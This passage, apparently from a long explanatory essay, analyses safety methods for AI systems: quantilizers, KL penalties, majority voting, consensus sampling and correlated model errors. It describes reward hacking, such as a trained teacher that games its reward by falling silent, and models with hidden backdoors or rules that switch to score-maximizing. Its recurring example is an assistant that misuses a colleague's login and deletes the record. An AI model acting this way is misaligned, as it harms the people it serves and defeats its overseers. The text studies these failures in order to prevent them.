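Write p(a) for the trusted probability of an action and P(a) for the quantilizer's. The third step divides trusted probabilities by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

P(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

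Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The quantilizer also has the highest estimated value of any method with this guarantee. To meet this bound for every possible kind of harm, a method must keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. It maximizes estimated value within those limits by starting with the top-ranked action and giving each action as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1.

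Developers already use a closely related method, best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if the model draws it at least once, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the original model. Best-of-N can still select bad answers if the scores are reliable only for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore lowers an answer's score when the scoring model's estimate is uncertain.

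### Ten thousand actions

Suppose actions from the trusted distribution cause a catastrophe one time in a million. With q = 1%, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000 per action. Over 10,000 actions, these limits add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If every action independently carried the maximum risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, compared with about 1% for careful people taking the same number of actions.

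A quantilizer's safety also depends on whether it chooses whole plans or individual steps. Suppose damage occurs only if an assistant takes three steps in a row: searching old folders for passwords, trying one, and deleting the record of having done so. People take each step 1% of the time when they have the opportunity, so they take all three once in a million times. A 1% quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is among people. If it chooses among whole plans, it takes all three steps at most once in 10,000 times. If it chooses each step separately, it can take all three every time, because the limit lets it raise the probability of each step from 1% to 100%.

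Ranking whole plans avoids this problem, but a plan for a week's work has too many possible versions to sample well. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms of separate decisions are independent, which is not true of the three steps above.

### The price of drifting from a base model

The more common method penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Reward models make mistakes, and according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the penalty is to limit the consequences by keeping the language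 model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for an answer y and π(y) is the new model's, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this quantity, so a larger β makes the penalty stricter. Software usually computes the penalty token by token and adds the reward at the end of the answer, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

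If the reference model takes some action one time in a million, a model that always takes it has a divergence from the reference of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats (20 bits). If the reference model took the action a thousand times less often, the divergence would increase by only another 6.9 nats.

Over a long task, a limit on how far a model can diverge from human text can easily leave room for very unlikely actions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set a limit of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, which they considered fairly tight. At the same rate per token, a 10,000-token task would have a limit of about 780 nats, enough to make 56 separate one-in-a-million actions certain.

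KL divergence limits rare actions only weakly because it averages logarithms. One way to compare it with other limits is to set each just loose enough to allow a 1% quantilizer, then calculate how likely a one-in-a-million action could become.

| Quantity limited | Highest probability of the action |
|---|---|
| Ratio to the trusted probability, for every action | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1% |
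| KL divergence | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 99% |

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) rather than its logarithm, then subtracts one, so it penalizes large ratios far more than KL does. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. Cohen and colleagues point out that it would permit actions that are impossible under the reference, while KL penalizes them infinitely. But language models give almost any text some probability, so this infinite penalty rarely applies.

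Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty on drift from the reference model can fail even when total drift is tiny. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in ten million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000 points above the rest. Giving that answer once in a thousand times raises the average reward by about 10 points and adds less than 0.01 nats of drift. The model would seem unchanged in nearly every conversation. This failure requires a reward model whose errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. The two open reward models that the team tested mostly didn't seem to have this problem, though later ones might.

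### The imitator and the people it imitates

These calculations all treat the reference model's probabilities as if they were people's. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, even if the model imitates people very well.

A model can stay fairly close to an imitator of people and still be far from people themselves, partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose people never log in with a stray password, and a model trained to imitate them does so with a probability of one in a thousand. By the measure its training minimizes, the imitator is almost perfect, only 0.001 nats from people. A second model that always logs in is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from people.

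Their main argument is about new situations. An ideal learner that has read ten years of an office's email could explain all of it with the rule "these people ask before using a login." The rule "these people ask before using a login until the first file dated 2030 arrives, and then do whatever maximizes the score" would also fit. The learner favors the first rule because it is shorter, but no email from before 2030 can rule out the second.

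If the extra clause takes Δ bits to write down, the learner must give the second rule at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Once the new file arrives, a system trained by reward can adopt the second rule using roughly Δ bits in total and follow it indefinitely, because after a few steps the imitator also predicts that the system will keep following it. A 100-bit clause would use about 69 nats, well within the 780 in the earlier example.

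Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized learner that considers every rule a computer could follow. The penalty depends on how simple the new event and the high-scoring behavior are, and not directly on how much human behavior the learner has seen. More data makes simple new events scarcer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

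The proof concerns an idealized model that no computer can run. It also shows only that a policy can score highly while staying close to the model of human text. Whether this is dangerous depends on a further argument that near-maximal reward usually involves something bad, such as taking control of the reward. Real language models learn from limited examples and have other tendencies, which could make them better or worse than the ideal.

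### The silent teacher

To test whether the mechanism appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model, played the student and also served as the reference. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point.

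With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages and used most of the budget on the first few. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so each further empty message used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

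A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations, though nobody measured this. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often, although its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

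An unresponsive teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment also used a crude reward and had only a handful of training runs, one of which the team discarded because the model had not learned to score well. But the experiment does support one important step in the argument, that reward training can find a simple behavior to which the imitator gives a low but not negligible probability, and can then continue it with little further penalty.

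The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar point from intuition. It suggests that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly constrains long-term plans, so a model could write well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat.

### Whether the penalty works, and what might replace it

In ordinary use, limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point works much better than setting no limit. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model on a small reward model and scored the results with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.4. Training without a penalty for moving away from it lowered the score to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is smaller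 than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

Their other tests suggest that what the penalty measures can matter more than its formula. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward counted the cost of insulin. A controller that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions, by either formula, left patients no better off than under the reference policy, but penalizing differences in both the actions and the situations reached improved their health considerably.

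The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for an assistant that works for hours. Such an assistant could overstep its permissions slightly many times, until nobody in the office could tell who changed what.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training a policy against the worst true goal that has a given correlation with the reward. This improved worst-case results in five test environments. The correlation holds only for situations that the reference policy visits. The true goal could be anything in other situations, so their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

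A policy can also do badly while staying well inside that range. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a model under a KL penalty can end up relying on a few shortcuts while incurring little penalty, as long as the reference model already uses them sometimes. The penalty discourages behavior that is rare in the reference model, but it does little to stop the policy from dropping most of what the reference does well. A very strict penalty also discourages improvement, because it discourages all change.

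Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had this penalty, but some developers have since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer. This removes one source of error, but the check can't detect whether the model used someone else's password to get the answer.

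*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one that steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model greatly change the reward. The new penalty usually did better than the KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. Any safety it provides doesn't come from keeping the model close to human text.

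### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what people would do. It keeps a set of plausible rules for their behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those rules gives it. Suppose three rules remain plausible:

| | Ask the owner | Log in | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Rule 2 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
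| Rule 3 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 90% | 0% | 3% |

The probabilities in the bottom row add up to 93%, and the system asks a person for help in the remaining 7% of cases. These requests become rare over time. If the true rule is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of people. Using this imitator repairs the anchor, but an action that people take one time in a million still adds at most 13.8 nats to the divergence if one of the plausible rules is right about it and the others don't give it a lower probability.

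Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. A group of ordinary models could approximate it, but only if at least one of them is right about each dangerous action.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that pursues reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is very large. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out the very low reward, so its expected reward falls below a threshold and a mentor takes over.

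If L is large enough, the agent provably never causes an event with a short description unless a mentor has caused it before. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the description. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor while consulting mentors less and less often. Like the pessimistic imitator, it can't be computed. It avoids harmless new things along with harmful ones, and it might build a successor without the same restriction.

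### How much bad text is too much

The guarantee of a quantilizer or a KL penalty depends on how rare harm is under the reference, in the situation at hand. An average over all office work doesn't help if it includes millions of occasions when nobody had a password to misuse. If the reference reproduces the relevant text, a small unsafe share is enough to use up the guarantee:

| Unsafe share of relevant text | Limit on harm per action, q = 1% | Cost of making the unsafe action certain |
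|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 13.8 nats |
| One in 10,000 | 1% | 9.2 nats |
| 1% | No limit | 4.6 nats |
| 30% | No limit | 1.2 nats |

Even if 99% of the relevant text is sound, a 1% quantilizer therefore has no guarantee of safety. If only a bare majority is sound, there is a guarantee only when q is around one half or more, which means choosing at random from the better half of ordinary actions.

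As a result, saturation takes far fewer documents. If a topic has 1,000 documents, all sound, a propagandist must add another 1,000 to tie the count, but only 11 to raise the unsafe share above 1%. Even one unsafe document raises the limit on harm to about 10%.

The guarantee can fail without any propagandist if designers and writers share the same mistake. *When to use quantilization* defends the method by arguing that designers may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable for mistakes people recognize. But if a popular setup guide has taught both the designers and most writers to share one administrator login, the practice will be common in the reference and missing from the list of harms. The mentors in Ebtekar and Cohen's scheme won't help if they learned from the same guide, because the agent may do anything simple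 that a mentor has already done.

Developers can choose a better reference than the web as a whole. In RLHF, the reference is often a model that has already trained on good examples, so post-training can make harmful behavior rare even where the corpus doesn't. But the safety-trained models that Angell and colleagues tested still gave rare harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a KL divergence of about 9 nats from that model would be enough to make the answer certain.

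It is also hard to show that a reference is safe enough. To be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million cases, a developer would need about three million independent examples of the relevant situation, none of them harmful. An automated check could also miss some harmful examples, as happened with the classifier that Mendu and colleagues used.

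## Whether agreement among answers or models is evidence of safety

Developers can also count votes after training. Their software can ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models, and act only on an answer that comes up often enough. Condorcet's conditions apply to these votes as they do to authors, so the majority is reliable if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong and the mistakes don't coincide.

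### Asking one model many times

Wang and others introduced the simplest version, called self-consistency, in 2022. A model works through the same problem several times at a temperature above zero, so its reasoning varies. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. Replies that favor asking count as the same answer however they are worded, whereas in greedy decoding their probability can be divided among different wordings.

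The attempts are independent once the model and the question are fixed, but more attempts only show with more certainty which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 attempts will select that answer about 98% of the time, whether the answer is to ask first or to log in.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that accuracy on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition leveled off after only about 8 attempts and was 43.3% after 32.

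### Rewarding the most common answer

Since 2025, researchers have also used the vote as a training reward. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies this to questions without supplied answers. The model answers each question many times. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

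Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report that majority voting among several attempts raised scores by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and tests. Their own method, which treats the attempts as a network instead of counting votes, raised them by 21.7 points and can sometimes recover a correct answer from the minority.

The reward has no connection to the truth, though, so it can also entrench the model's most common error. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, and the wrong answer leads each time, the shares change as follows:

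| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Right answer | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% |

With 64 attempts per question, the right answer still has about a 30% chance of winning the first vote by luck. After one round in favor of the wrong answer, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* by following individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics tests, the models learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems after starting with no correct answers, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from problems they could already solve some of the time and learned to solve more reliably.

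The damage depended heavily on how good the model was before training. On one test, a small Llama model got worse on 53.8% of problems, even though its average score did not fall. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the right answer had won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training. A stronger Qwen model already solved 74.4% of the problems reliably and got worse on only 0.8%. This is consistent with Condorcet's threshold, because the procedure helps where the model is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong.

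Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the vote. One is chance, because a limited number of attempts may not show which answer the model favors, and more attempts reduce this error. The other is that the model may favor a wrong answer, which in general nobody can detect without outside information, so Estlund's objection about the answer key applies to machines too.

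Several fixes help. Lin and colleagues gave a small reward to common minority answers and often skipped training on problems where a contested answer had suddenly become dominant. This cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can reject a false answer even if it is the most common one. A tool can check arithmetic, but whether an assistant may use a colleague's login depends on what the colleague and the employer have agreed to.

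### Consensus sampling

Using several models at least means that the votes don't all come from the same source. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models that comes with a guarantee. It is mainly concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text or a weakness planted in a program. The method returns only outputs that several models could plausibly have produced, because an answer that only one model would give, however brilliant, might come from a malicious model.

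They begin with a simplified version, the median distribution. For every possible output, take the probability that each model gives it, keep the middle value, and rescale these values to add up to 1. In the following example, three of five models are safe and two always log in:

| Output | Safe A | Safe B | Safe C | Unsafe D | Unsafe E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
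| Ask the colleague | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Log in | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 100% | 100% | 0.0001% |

The medians add up to about 60%, so after rescaling them to total 100%, the chance of logging in is about 1.7 in a million. If we instead picked one of the five models at random, the chance would be 40%.

The general bound depends on how much the safe models overlap. To calculate the overlap Δ, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output and add these up. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. In the table it is about 0.6. If s safe models form a majority and each has a probability of at most ε of an unsafe output, then

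probability of an unsafe output ≤ sε/Δ

When most of the models are safe, the median probability for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The medians of all unsafe outputs therefore add up to at most sε, and the medians of all outputs add up to at least Δ. After the medians are rescaled to sum to 1, the total probability of unsafe outputs is at most sε/Δ.

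Suppose three of five models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output, and their overlap is 0.1. The bound is 3 × 0.000001/0.1, or three in 100,000. That is thirty times the risk of using one of the safe models alone, but the bound holds even if no one knows which models are safe.

There is no efficient way to sample from the median distribution, and nobody can calculate the overlap without knowing which models are safe. The full algorithm avoids both problems. A developer chooses s, the number of the k models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The program then does the following:

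1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

With s = 3 in the example above, "log in" comes up in 40% of attempts, but the program accepts it 2.5 times in a million. It accepts "ask the user" a third of the time, because the two unsafe models would never produce it, which lowers the average of the three lowest figures.

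Together, the first and third steps make the chance of returning a given output in one attempt equal to the average of its s lowest probabilities. That can't be more than its average probability under the s safest models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and R attempts gives the guarantee:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

Like the quantilizer's bound, this bound holds without a list of the harmful outputs, and it holds even when the safe models are a minority. In the example, ten attempts limit the risk to ten in a million, and the program abstains about 11% of the time. With twenty attempts it abstains about 1% of the time, but the limit on the risk doubles.

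After the last failure, the program in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, instead of always abstaining.

### What consensus sampling assumes

If most of the models are unsafe on a prompt, consensus favors the unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues note that the bound on the median distribution applies equally to safe outputs, so an unsafe majority makes safe outputs rare. Their full algorithm gives no protection when every model is unsafe. It is better suited to stopping a backdoor planted in one or two models than to stopping a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training), because some jailbreaks work on nearly every model.

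Safe models may also overlap very little. If one always writes "Please check with the owner first" and another always writes "You should ask the owner", they give the same advice but have no overlap. The overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer, so the program may almost always abstain on long answers. Letting the models choose from a short list of actions would help in the password example, but not when the task is to write a program or an essay.

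The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up with use, as it does for a quantilizer.

These theorems all assume that enough models are safe on the prompt at hand. They don't assume that the models make mistakes independently, but whether the models fail together affects how often enough of them are safe. Suppose each of five models is unsafe on 1% of prompts. If their failures are independent, three or more fail on the same prompt about once in 100,000 prompts. If they always fail together, all five fail once in 100 prompts.

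### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers have measured how often models fail together, mostly in panels of models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

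The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

Obvious remedies did not make the models' votes independent. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, apparently because they reasoned in similar ways. The three pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors each combined models from different companies.

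Some of Kohli's questions are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. A rough estimate that treats people as interchangeable puts panels of ten people at about four to six votes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right for only 84.3%. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in both studies.

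| Panel | Question | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, nine models | The same, other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, nine models | Which explanation fits better? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, nine models | Which answer is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, fifteen models | Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

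This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since finding the best model takes an answer key. Shared errors were also only part of the reason the legal panel did badly. The panel included two models with accuracies below 60%, and weak voters can make the majority less accurate than the strongest voter even if all their errors are independent. With only three wrong options per question, some agreement on wrong answers is also inevitable.

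The errors of better models don't seem to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered about 350 models on one of its tests, found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across all the leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models, so using different companies' models did not make errors less correlated.

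One of their tests used human preferences collected for safety training. On this test, the same three models were worth 1.4 votes, and their majority was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. A panel of eleven that mixed leading models with small open ones was worth 3.1 votes and was right 71.3% of the time. The small models were less accurate but made different mistakes. The test used only 300 pairs of answers, so these differences in accuracy could be chance.

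### One model checking another

The smallest panel has two members, as when one model checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine how often both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, the rate is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% will pass both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making the models better at rejecting false claims can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

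Their measurements fit this. They tested fifteen open models, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers instead, as many as 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

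Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake, because the claims contradict each other. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

### When agreement works well

Agreement between models can be excellent evidence that a mathematical answer is correct. Liu had a Qwen model write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. One method was a vote among four models from different companies, each of which solved the problem once without seeing the others' work. Others included four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

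| Test | Self-consistency | Best trained verifier | Vote of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 95.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| 2024 competition (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 2025 competition (30 problems) | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Graduate science (198 questions) | 33.3% | 32.3% | 35.9% |

The vote needed no training and did at least as well as every verifier on every test. Its lead over the best verifier could have been due to chance, but it clearly beat the other three on MATH-500. On the 2024 competition it could not have done better, because the Qwen model had written no correct solution to the problems the vote missed.

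The correlation between errors across families was 0.47 for Liu's models, compared with an average of 0.39 for Kohli's, so Liu's models did not fail more independently. The difference in results seems to come from what the models said when they were wrong. A competition problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so four mistaken models will probably give four different answers, and two correct models can outvote them. Kohli's questions had only one or two wrong options, so mistaken models had to converge on them. Krestnikov found the same contrast between scattered and coherent errors in training.

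Liu's "shared-error floor" is the share of problems on which all the models give the same wrong answer. It was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on graduate science, and 14.3% on a general knowledge test with up to ten options. When all the models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on graduate science. In some of the unanimous errors there, every model had applied the same textbook convention where it didn't fit.

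The models also need to be similarly capable. Liu found that a vote does not beat the best model when the models differ greatly in capability.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to choose a better panel of models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to open-ended requests and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, since responses that share structure compress better as a pair. On unrelated tests, panels of five models whose responses had little structure in common gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels, a useful reduction that still left about nine-tenths of the errors.

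### Voting rules that allow for dependence

Someone who knows how judges' errors are related can weigh their votes accordingly. Suppose judges A and B are each right 70% of the time and always agree, while C is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of them. A and B call an action safe, and C calls it unsafe. Someone who treats all three as independent multiplies the odds from A and B, getting (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1 in favor of safe, which outweighs C's 4 to 1 in favor of unsafe. But B's vote adds no evidence to A's, so together they favor safe by only about 2.3 to 1, and C should prevail.

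Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, develop this into a general method. An Ising model gives each judge a weight and each pair of judges a term for how strongly their votes go together. If those pair terms are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. Otherwise, the best rule also depends on which judges agreed with each other. They prove that if a hidden factor influences all the judges, methods that assume independence can remain worse than the best rule no matter how many judges are added. Their method beat the classical ones on three real datasets.

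Other attempts have helped less. The standard methods Kohli tried, which weight judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. A method that used the correlations between judges closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Reweighting can prevent double counting, but it can't add a judgment that none of the models made.

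Hossain and colleagues also show that the average correlation can mislead. They changed the reference answers so that a group of judges who shared a bias toward answers in a certain position were wrong more often. As they changed more reference answers, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes seemed to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was becoming less reliable. Ignoring support from the biased group helped in that case, but did slightly worse than a simple majority when no group shared a bias. They advise testing voting rules on a small set of trusted answers, about a hundred in their experiments.

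Too little disagreement can be a warning sign that advisers are not independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will take each side in about 61% of cases. Nine independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would all be right on about 3% of questions if every question were equally hard, but the actual panel was unanimous on 32%. Easy questions also produce unanimity, so an auditor would have to allow for difficulty before attributing the agreement to dependence.

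### From accuracy to conduct

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether models answer correctly, not how they act. Unsafe conduct could be more like Colombian law than competition mathematics. When an assistant lacks permission to update a report, for example, the most obvious unsafe option is to log in as a colleague. Models that go wrong may well all choose that option, while the others split their votes among the safe ones.

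*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on conduct. It tested seven small open models from three families on the same 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. A judge model, which agreed well with human reviewers, found that 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model. Of these, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven.

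Unanimous failures are rare, but far more common than they would be if the models failed independently. Given individual failure rates between 1.5% and 6.2%, seven independent models would all fail on about one prompt in 30 billion. Much of the excess must come from differences among the prompts, since a harmless question gives no model much opportunity to fail.

The published counts also show how different voting rules would have performed. There were 1,535 harmful responses, too many for three or fewer models to have failed on each of the remaining prompts, so at least 103 prompts must have drawn harmful responses from four or more models. A majority vote would therefore have complied with harmful requests on at least 1.7% of prompts, which is better than the average model's 3.7% but no better than the best model's 1.5%. If a single refusal had been enough to block a response, only the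 18 unanimous failures (0.3% of prompts) would have remained.

A veto like this seems more promising for safety than a majority vote. Consensus sampling is similar in that a few low probabilities can block an output. But one overcautious model can stop useful work, and these counts don't measure how often that would happen. The prompts were also single requests to small models. An assistant working for several hours makes many decisions, and the other models would have to check each one or judge the whole plan.

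A direct test would give a dozen current models several hundred office tasks with real tools, including the locked sales report. People would decide beforehand which actions were unsafe. Each model would attempt every task a hundred times, so that researchers could distinguish occasional unsafe actions from consistent ones. They would then compare the best single model, a majority vote, a veto and consensus sampling, counting the unsafe actions and the harmless tasks left undone. When several models failed the same task, researchers would check whether they had taken the same unsafe action.

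Researchers could also test whether shared text makes models fail together. They might continue pretraining six open models, giving three of them thousands of rewritten copies of a guide that treats shared logins as normal. The other three would each get a guide that treats a different bad habit as normal. If shared text matters, the first three models should often use shared logins on the same tasks, so that a majority vote among them favors doing so, while each of the other three should usually be outvoted on its own bad habit. If all six failed on the same tasks whatever they had read, the cause would more likely be the tasks or something the models had learned earlier.
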